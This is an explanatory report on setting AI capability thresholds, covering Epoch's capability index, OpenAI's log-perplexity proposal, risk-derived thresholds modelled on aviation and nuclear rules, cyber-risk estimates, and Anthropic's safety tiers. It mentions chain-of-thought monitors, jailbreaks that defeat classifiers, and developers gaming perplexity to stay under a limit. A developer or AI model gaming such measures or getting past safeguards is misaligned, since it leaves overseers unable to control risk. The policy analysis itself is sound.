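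**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. A model one unit above that difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above it should score 88 per cent. Once every model scores close to 100 per cent on the existing benchmarks, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the same scale.

According to Epoch AI, the highest value on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models that don't reason at length. An index could therefore support a limit for years, whereas a single benchmark might last one. But the index's values are imprecise compared with the speed of progress. Epoch gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a value of 144.6, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3, which covers four months of progress at the current pace. If duties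 began at 145, nobody could say whether this model had reached that value. Gemini 3 Pro, a later and stronger model, has a value of 154.0 and a wider interval, from 151.5 to 158.4. This interval extends further above the value than below it, as expected for a model that gets most of the available questions right.

The points on the scale are evenly spaced only because the statistical model assumes a particular curve, and another reasonable curve would space them differently. The points also don't correspond to any real-world quantity, so a developer that wanted a safety margin of ten points couldn't say how much less dangerous a model ten points lower would be. An index of general capability can also miss a specialised model that is very good at designing viruses but mediocre at most other things, so a standard would still need tests of specific dangerous abilities.

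### Log-perplexity

A language model learns by predicting text. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Developers call this long phase pretraining and its product a base model. Log-perplexity measures the base model's average error on text that it hasn't seen:

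**L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N**

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e^L.

Suppose the test text is four tokens from a computer program, and the model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22, −2.30 and −0.11, so L is 3.32 / 4, or 0.83. The perplexity is 2.3, so the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Most of the error comes from the third token. If the model had given that token a probability of 0.2 and the others the same probabilities as before, L would be 0.66.

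Log-perplexity gives very early warning because a developer can track it during training and often predict its final value from much smaller runs. A company could therefore stop before it reached a limit. A benchmark usually needs a finished model and a good deal of elicitation. Log-perplexity also reflects any gain in efficiency, which compute does not. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred it to compute for this reason, although he wasn't sure it was exactly right for controlling the pace of development.

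### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for log-perplexity in an OpenAI essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November 2026. In his account, a developer builds a large computer and pretrains a model on it, which creates abilities that are hard to predict. Prompting, further training and other techniques then bring those abilities out. If that is right, progress should be measured at pretraining, and OpenAI has used log-perplexity to do so for years. The essay published the company's figures from GPT-3.5 onwards.

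OpenAI measures these values on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. The middle column below converts each value into the typical probability the model gives the right token (e^−L, assuming natural logarithms).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
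|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation, and the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he can't predict |

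The last row is an extrapolation. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that the breakthroughs came once OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research, perhaps as soon as 2027, because that field also has a history of overlooking simple ideas for years. A model that found such ideas would help build a better model, which would find more of them. He expects AI to speed up safety research too, but not enough to keep pace.

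OpenAI's chart already shows a steep improvement in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term investments in research and computers and only a smaller part to automation, although he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, took the chart as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining hasn't plateaued. For a standard, this means the indicator can still register further improvement.

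Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and how to attack one another's arguments that these models are safe, by the time anyone first uses one. He also proposes a first common limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, with further limits to follow. No developer would cross the first limit until the industry had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

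Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be. He expects new abilities in the 0.68 to 0.70 window but doesn't propose it as the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no date either. Reuters found that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Of the seven parts of a standard, he has offered an indicator and part of a statement of basis.

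He acknowledges four weaknesses of the indicator. Developers use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

### Comparing one company with another

The same day, Suleyman announced that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, called Microsoft the first lab to respond. If this was the model Suleyman had described to staff in October as stronger than OpenAI's, he made a more modest claim when he had results from a shared test.

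This comparison works because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Other companies use different tokenizers, which affects log-perplexity because it is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total error of 200 (the sum of −ln p over the whole file). If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other's cuts it into 200 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. The tokenizer alone produces this gap, which is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models that Pachocki describes as transformative. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, notes that he can lower perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary. A company whose model is close to a common limit could just as easily raise the model's perplexity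 to avoid crossing it.

Suleyman suggested bits per byte as a remedy. It divides the total error by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens:

**bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)**

Both models in the example now score 200 / (0.693 × 1,000), or about 0.29. Microsoft already publishes bits per byte for its base models on code, science, mathematics and question answering, so this part of the problem is fairly easy to solve.

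A model's bits per byte depends on how closely its training data resembles the test text. A model trained on a lot of code in OpenAI's style will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model that wasn't. Companies would need a common test text, and they couldn't publish it, because it could then get into the training data and lower the measured error. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data is a special case, as Suleyman acknowledged. A wider scheme would probably need an outside body to keep the text secret and run the tests. It would also need text on several subjects, because if the text were all code, a company could stay within a limit by training its model on less code.

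In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) mainly wants, at first, to see how the score changes from one model to the next within each company, and he thinks comparing companies can wait. Those changes would show outsiders whether progress was speeding up, but they couldn't support a common limit, because two companies' models might both score 0.70 and still be very different.

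The tokenizer may matter even when comparing OpenAI's own models. The company changed tokenizers after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens. If it split OpenAI's code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a newer model at 0.91 would predict the code as well as an older one at about 0.86, and an uncorrected chart would not show that improvement.

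Several people outside OpenAI supported publication. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many schemes to control the pace of AI, and hoped other companies would publish their scores. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanked the company and complained that Anthropic had shared less. On 30 November Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to release their scores. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations. Because it has just sold shares to the public, US securities rules restrict what it can safely publish until 14 December, so its silence may be weak evidence of what it thinks of the proposal.

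### Three years of progress that barely register

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but their log-perplexity scores differ little on OpenAI's chart. In that time the models went from answering questions to writing large programs and doing long calculations. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and from training after the base model was finished. Log-perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

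Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A regulator watching log-perplexity instead would have seen OpenAI make almost no progress over the same period. The index could be wrong about how much progress sped up, since developers train their models for the kinds of question that benchmarks contain, but it is much less likely to be wrong that progress did speed up.

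Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its log-perplexity. He would presumably answer that GPT-4 already had these capabilities and that later work only brought them out. Even if that is how models learn, a person who can build a weapon with a model's help is equally dangerous whether the model's ability was latent or new. A limit on log-perplexity alone would also push companies towards work it doesn't count, since a company that had reached the limit could keep its base model and spend its whole budget on reasoning.

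Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI training, is concerned that the recent shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. For example, newer training data might include code that resembles the snapshot, which would help the models predict the snapshot without making them much more capable in general. A second test set from a different source would help settle the question.

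### The unknown floor

No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because no one can predict every word a person will write. The lowest possible value is the entropy of the text, which measures how inherently unpredictable it is. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know this value for its test set. He expects smaller improvements in log-perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this minimum.

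An older argument suggests why. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains an approach that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed in 2023, in which lowering log-perplexity is equivalent to lengthening the time a model can survive a Turing test. A simplified version uses an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the human writer and the model each are to produce any token. The judge reads a text by the human and wants to be sure, at odds of 100 to 1, that the model didn't write it. The number of tokens needed is about:

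**ln 100 / (L − floor)**

| Log-perplexity | Tokens needed if the floor is 0.60 | Tokens needed if the floor is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.70 | 46 | 15 |
| 0.65 | 92 | 18 |

With a floor of 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 doubles the length of text the judge needs, and a further fall of 0.05 doubles it again. With a floor of 0.40, the same improvements have much less effect. The significance of 0.70 therefore depends on the floor, which nobody knows, and a developer needs at least a rough estimate of it to choose a sensible safety margin.

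This approach could badly underestimate the danger, however, because a model can evidently produce valuable research long before its papers would fool an ideal judge. Liu estimated that scaling up a model until it could write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, Pachocki reported groundbreaking mathematics from a model at about 0.76.

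### From predicting text to causing harm

A lower log-perplexity doesn't guarantee more accurate answers. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have made this objection. Suppose two models answer questions with two possible answers. Model A is right 8 times out of 10 and always gives its answer a probability of 80 per cent, so its log-perplexity is 0.50. Model B is right 9 times out of 10 but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9 per cent, so its one confident mistake raises its log-perplexity to 0.69. B is more accurate but has the worse score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes the more general point that a more confident new model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. A limit on log-perplexity would therefore understate the capability of an overconfident model.

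The engineer Andrew O'Shei makes a broader objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026). He agrees that developers should have to demonstrate control before they go further, but thinks the score can't show what a model will do when someone gives it the password to a working computer system. He would test whether models complete tasks, respect the limits of their access and behave safely in isolated environments. These tests would measure danger more directly, but they would bring back the problems of benchmarks. Someone has to think of the dangerous task in advance, and Pachocki is concerned about abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

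EPA could base a perchlorate limit on lower iodide uptake because scientists understood how it leads to injury. Log-perplexity is also a precursor, but nobody yet understands how a given score leads to a given ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale, and Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear beforehand. Mowshowitz also questions how much of the jump in mathematics the score explains, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. For now, a limit of 0.70 would be based on a pattern in one company's models, measured on one company's code.

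## Deriving a capability threshold from a level of acceptable risk

A developer can also set a capability threshold by deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out how capable a model would have to be to create that much risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

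One of their examples is a rule that limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage. They consider such a rule more principled than a capability threshold because it sets the acceptable level of risk directly. But it is harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate that likelihood reliably. So for now they would let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them.

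Companies often set capability thresholds without first stating how much risk they will accept. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes thresholds as a way for developers to keep risks within acceptable levels. Yet many company frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to their real-world impact, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* says a framework should define the maximum risk its company will accept. Without that figure, outsiders can't show that a threshold is too high.

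### Targets for aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators have derived failure limits from an acceptable accident rate for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration limits each type of failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by failures in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it and divided by a hundred, which gives one in a billion for each. They admit in their guidance that the hundred is arbitrary.

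Nuclear regulators also start from an acceptable risk of death. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Engineers can't easily check a reactor design against that goal, so the commission also has a target for an earlier event. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Like the core-damage target, a capability threshold limits something that comes before the harm and that experts can assess.

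Britain's nuclear regulator uses two figures for each harm. Operators should at least meet the first, and inspectors stop asking for improvements once a plant reaches the second.

| Harm from accidents at a British nuclear site | Level to meet (per year) | Objective (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person living nearby | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

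Under the Dutch rules, the allowed probability of an accident falls faster than the death toll rises. An accident that kills at least ten people may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000. For at least a hundred deaths the limit is 1 in 10 million, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely. A developer that sets an acceptable risk for AI would have to decide whether to be equally averse to very large disasters.

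Regulators can roughly check their nuclear targets against experience. Up to 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the rate set by the American target, although only one of the five reactors was American. Nobody can make a similar check for pandemics caused with an AI model's help, because none has happened.

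### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.001 yearly probability, or one in a thousand, that its model leads to a particular severe harm. It expects five serious attempts a year to misuse the model. It thinks that 10 per cent of the attempts will get past its safeguards, and that 20 per cent of successful attacks will cause the severe harm. All these inputs are made up. For small probabilities, the risk the model adds is about:

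**added risk = attempts × share past safeguards × added chance of success × share causing severe harm**

The developer wants to know how much the model may add to an attempt's chance of success, so it solves for that term:

**0.001 / (5 × 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.01**

The model may raise an attempt's chance of success by at most one percentage point, for example from 1 per cent to 2 per cent.

The answer moves a long way when the inputs change:

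| Change | Largest acceptable addition (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50 attempts a year | 0.1 |
| Every attempt gets past the safeguards | 0.1 |
| Only 1% of attempts get past the safeguards | 10 |
| Only 2% of successes cause the severe harm | 10 |
| Acceptable risk of 0.0001 a year | 0.1 |
| Original inputs, with a tenfold safety margin | 0.1 |
| Attempts and both shares all three times higher | 0.04 |
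| Attempts and both shares all three times lower | 27 |

A guess about terrorists could easily be wrong by a factor of three, yet the last two rows differ by a factor of about 700. A tenfold margin wouldn't protect the developer if all three of its guesses were three times too low. The margin offers more protection if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. In that case, if each guess has a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of three, the developer will underestimate the risk by more than tenfold about one time in nine. But the errors may well not be independent, since a developer that underestimates how determined attackers are will probably underestimate both the number of attempts and the share that get past its safeguards.

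The developer still has to turn one percentage point into something a tester can look for. Suppose the attack has four steps, and attackers who reach them succeed 80, 50, 25 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. Multiplying these gives the 1 per cent chance of success. A model that doubles the chance at the last step, to 20 per cent, uses up the whole allowance, while one that makes the first step certain adds only a quarter of a percentage point. So the developer might write its threshold as "doubles an attacker's chance of completing the hardest step". *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) recommends looking for such bottlenecks so that researchers know which benchmarks to build.

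A threshold written this way can still miss a dangerous model. If a model raises the chance of success at each of the three harder steps by half, an attempt's overall chance of success rises from 1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. That increase is more than twice what is permitted, even though the model hasn't doubled the chance at any step.

### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cybercrime is the easiest risk to model with real inputs instead of invented ones, because it happens constantly and costs money that people can count. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, assuming that AI gives the attackers no real help.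 Multiplying these four numbers gives the expected yearly damage.

They then asked how each number would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. A computer then repeatedly drew a full set of values from one expert at a time and multiplied them, so the final range includes the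 experts' disagreements.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. The estimates implied that the best models of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that a model able to solve every benchmark task would raise it further.

The ransomware scenario used both human and simulated experts, so the researchers could compare their estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. For the increase in total damage, the two groups' results differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The average of the human results was higher than at least three quarters of them, so a small share of very high values largely determined it.

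In two scenarios, the estimates implied that current AI reduced the expected damage. One was espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI tools might hinder highly skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages without reflecting any judgment about AI. The way an estimator expresses uncertainty can evidently help turn an estimated increase in risk into a decrease. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they left out safeguards and defenders' responses.

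Anterola and colleagues also compared their estimate with a legal benchmark. Their baseline was an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, so the choice of source alone can change the baseline thirtyfold. They then estimated the damage that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release would give them.

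That percentage implies that public release would add about $67 billion a year. If the true cost of cybercrime were at the bottom of the interval, the same calculation would allow 7.5 per cent, and at the top, 0.75 per cent. This range reflects only uncertainty in the baseline. The researchers say the other inputs are their own guesses. The $1 billion benchmark comes from the definitions of catastrophic risk in California's and New York's laws, and the researchers acknowledge that California's figure applies to a single incident, not a year's total. Their firmest conclusion is that public release would add more than $1 billion a year even with the lowest baseline.

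The capability threshold they propose doesn't depend on any of this. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Duties begin once a model given 100 million tokens completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model completed it before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview in six. To keep one lucky run from triggering the duties, the researchers apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval, but with the method they chose, a single success puts that lower end above zero.

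They say the threshold would stand even if the damage estimates changed. This makes it robust, and companies may find it easier to agree on than a disputed dollar figure. But a society willing to accept twice as much cybercrime would get the same threshold, so it doesn't really come from a level of acceptable risk. They tried the same method for biological weapons and found the evidence too thin to support any number.

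### Absolute and marginal risk

The worked example limits marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. A limit on absolute risk would cover the total risk from all sources, which may already have reached that limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if current trends continue. They still put it above 5 per cent for all 24 kinds with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations.

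A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2 per cent a year, which is 20 times the acceptable risk in the worked example. If the experts are right about even one of these risks, a developer that started from the same limit on total risk would conclude that no new model could be allowed to add any risk. But the figures are opinions about AI as a whole, and the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a fifth of what Anterola and colleagues think cybercrime already costs each year.

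*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that companies generally prefer marginal risk but don't all measure it from the same baseline. For its cyberattack threshold, Google DeepMind measures the risk a model adds relative to a world without generative AI. A company can also compare its model with those already on the market, a baseline that rises with every release, including the company's own.

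Ziosi and colleagues relay an objection to this from Alaga and Chen, who liken it to boiling a frog. Suppose each company promises that no model will add more than 0.001 to the yearly risk compared with the best model already available. Several companies then release ten models, one after another, and each adds 0.0009. Every company has kept its promise, but the yearly risk has risen by 0.009, nine times what each called acceptable.

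Developers reply that a company controls only its own models. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, holding back an equally capable one protects almost nobody and may drive customers to the less careful company. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind saying that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI tries to answer the frog objection in its Preparedness Framework. The company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

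The reply is right about a single release but doesn't solve the problem of ten, because "doesn't meaningfully increase" is another marginal test, and each company in the example could pass it. Measuring every company's model against the world before generative AI would stop the drift, but a company could then breach its limit by releasing a model that made no practical difference.

US air pollution law deals with this problem by limiting both the increase in pollution and the total. In most areas with clean air, new industrial plants may together add no more than 4 micrograms per cubic metre to the yearly average of PM2.5. Regulators measure the increase from a baseline set when the first large plant applies for a permit. Later applicants get whatever the earlier ones have left, and the total still may not exceed the national standard of 9.0. EPA does something similar when it subtracts the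 perchlorate people get from food in setting a limit for drinking water. An AI version would need someone with authority over all developers and a way to measure how much of the allowance each model had used.

### The missing dose-response curve

A toxicologist sets a reference dose using a dose-response curve from an experiment. The closest equivalent for AI is the set of estimates that Murray and colleagues collected, which relate benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty to expected damage. They say that no objective data link a benchmark score to the factors in their model, so the curve consists of opinions. One expert gave the same estimate for every task associated with one factor. Another gave a figure one-third of the baseline that was supposed to be the starting point. The human experts' curve for total damage rose steadily with difficulty, but the simulated experts' curve went up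 and down.

Toxicologists and AI developers also extrapolate their curves in opposite directions. Toxicologists see harm at high doses and estimate the harm at low ones, and whatever shape they assume for the curve, they know that a dose of zero has no effect. AI developers see little harm from today's models and must estimate the harm from much more capable ones, with no such fixed point to guide them. As one would expect, the human experts' estimates varied more as the assumed capability rose.

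More data on observed harm would help, but a developer can't reasonably wait for harm to occur, and even for cybercrime the records are poor. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers rarely publicise their failures, so nobody has a good count of attempts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* defends relying on experts when records are lacking, and notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same. But the commission's experts judge machines that have run for decades, and much of their uncertainty is about parts that engineers can test.

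The comparison also fails because perchlorate in drinking water has no benefit, so the only argument against a strict limit is the cost of removing it. A model's ability to find security flaws is valuable. TitanCA, an AI system cited by Anterola and colleagues, found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, and the same list would help someone repair the software or attack it. A threshold that delays this ability could leave the flaws in place for longer. Medicines are a better comparison here than pollutants, because a drug regulator also has to weigh good and bad effects of the same substance.

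### What an uncertainty factor could mean

A developer can apply an uncertainty factor to a probability, but doing so makes no sense for a capability score. Dividing one percentage point of added risk by ten gives a tenth of that risk. The developer could also state which source of uncertainty each factor covers, as toxicologists do. For example, it might use a factor of 3 because real attackers are more motivated than the volunteers in its tests, and another 3 because someone may find a better way to prompt the model after release.

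The developer couldn't claim that 3 is the right number. Toxicologists have spent decades comparing animals with people and have found that a factor of 10 is usually about enough, but nobody has a similar set of comparisons between what models did in tests and what attackers later did with them.

The margin may also make the threshold impossible to test. In the four-step attack, a tenfold margin means that the model can raise the chance of success at the last step from 10 per cent to only 11, instead of 20. An experiment could reliably detect a rise to 20 per cent with about 200 people in each group, but would need about 15,000 in each to detect a rise to 11. In practice, the developer would have to treat any measurable help as crossing the threshold. EPA similarly chose a loss of one IQ point partly because its data couldn't resolve a smaller one.

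Multiplying known risks by a factor cannot account for an attack that nobody has yet thought of. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If they never attempt this today, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by ten still gives zero. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, but a margin that multiplies known risks gives little protection against them.

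### Whether numbers this uncertain should bind anyone

Supporters of risk estimates argue that setting a threshold without one still involves a guess, but a hidden one. A company that promises safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" help has made some judgement about attackers, safeguards and acceptable harm, which outsiders can't see. Murray and colleagues think that publishing numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. They also think that a company which never estimates risk can't say how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, adds that estimates would let governments compare AI with established dangers and set measurable red lines. A number can also be useful in law without being accurate. Aircraft designers, for example, still have to meet a limit that regulators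 reached by assuming a hundred possible failures.

The argument against a binding number is that much depends on its inputs, which the company usually supplies. In the worked example, a developer whose model adds 5 percentage points is at five times its limit. It could meet the limit by assuming that 2 per cent of attempts get past its safeguards instead of 10, and no outsider could prove it wrong. A precise figure may also make a guess look like a measurement. The calculation also has to start from an acceptable level of risk, and there is no agreement on what that level is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes the lack of accepted criteria for intolerable risk as a persistent challenge, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

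For now the critics are right about the final number, because a regulator couldn't fairly fine a company over an estimate that reasonable people could put 27 times higher or lower. But the regulator could still require each developer to publish the risk it accepts, every input and a range for the result, with duties beginning when a model reaches a capability that testers can check. Anyone could then point out if the published inputs implied a much lower threshold than the company had adopted.

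The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But the code lets them define those thresholds by capability, so a company can comply without stating a probability.

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to eventually decide how much risk is acceptable, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make that choice for everyone else. They also think risk thresholds should inform decisions more directly if risk estimates become more reliable. Aviation reached that point after regulators had studied many crashes, but AI developers can't responsibly gather evidence that way.

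## How capability tiers are divided and what each one requires

Because nobody can yet reliably calculate how much risk an ability adds, most companies describe in words the abilities that worry them and sort these into tiers, each with its own requirements. They have to decide how many tiers to have, how far apart to place them, and how much detail to settle before any model reaches them. Anthropic was the first to set up such tiers, and modelled them on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

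### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Each level is a set of precautions that adds to the level below.

| Level | Typical germ | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, no food at the bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, and a ventilated cabinet for work that could throw germs into the air |
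| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Air that flows inwards only, and two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits with their own air supply, in an isolated part of the building |

A separate scale of four risk groups classifies germs by how ill they make people and whether doctors can treat or prevent the illness. The two scales usually match, but a laboratory chooses its precautions based on the work it plans to do. HIV is in risk group 3, yet hospitals test blood for it at biosafety level 2, because a blood test is much less dangerous than growing the virus in bulk.

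Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

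An ASL rated both a model and its safeguards on one scale, whereas biology uses two. The single scale was awkward because a model can have alarming capabilities in biology and ordinary ones in everything else. Anthropic separated the two ratings in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines an ASL Standard as a set of technical and operational measures, and uses a separate list of capability thresholds to determine when a model needs them.

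Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. The company now uses ASLs only to describe safeguards it already has. It found lists of required controls too rigid for future capabilities, so it instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

ASL-3 still matters in practice because Anthropic promises to keep protections at least that strong. Anthropic (2026) reproduces a 2024 plan for four layers of protection against misuse in its log of policy updates. Under this plan, the company limits who can use a model with looser safeguards. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check requests and answers in real time. Slower checks look for anything the classifiers missed, and staff respond quickly to each new jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. ASL-3 also includes security measures against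 theft of the model's weights.

Biologists can divide risks into tiers more easily than AI developers can. A laboratory usually knows which germ it will handle before the germ arrives, while a developer has to train a model to find out what it can do. Biologists could also stop at level 4, because a room that safely holds Ebola will probably hold anything worse. A more capable AI model may be better at getting past its safeguards, so developers can't assume that the protections for the top tier will work for every later model. Laboratories also try to keep germs in, whereas AI companies make their money by giving millions of people access to their models.

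### Anthropic's plan for itself and its advice to everyone

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. One concerns AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up. The table shows the other three, with what Anthropic plans to do for each and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at ASL-3 or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
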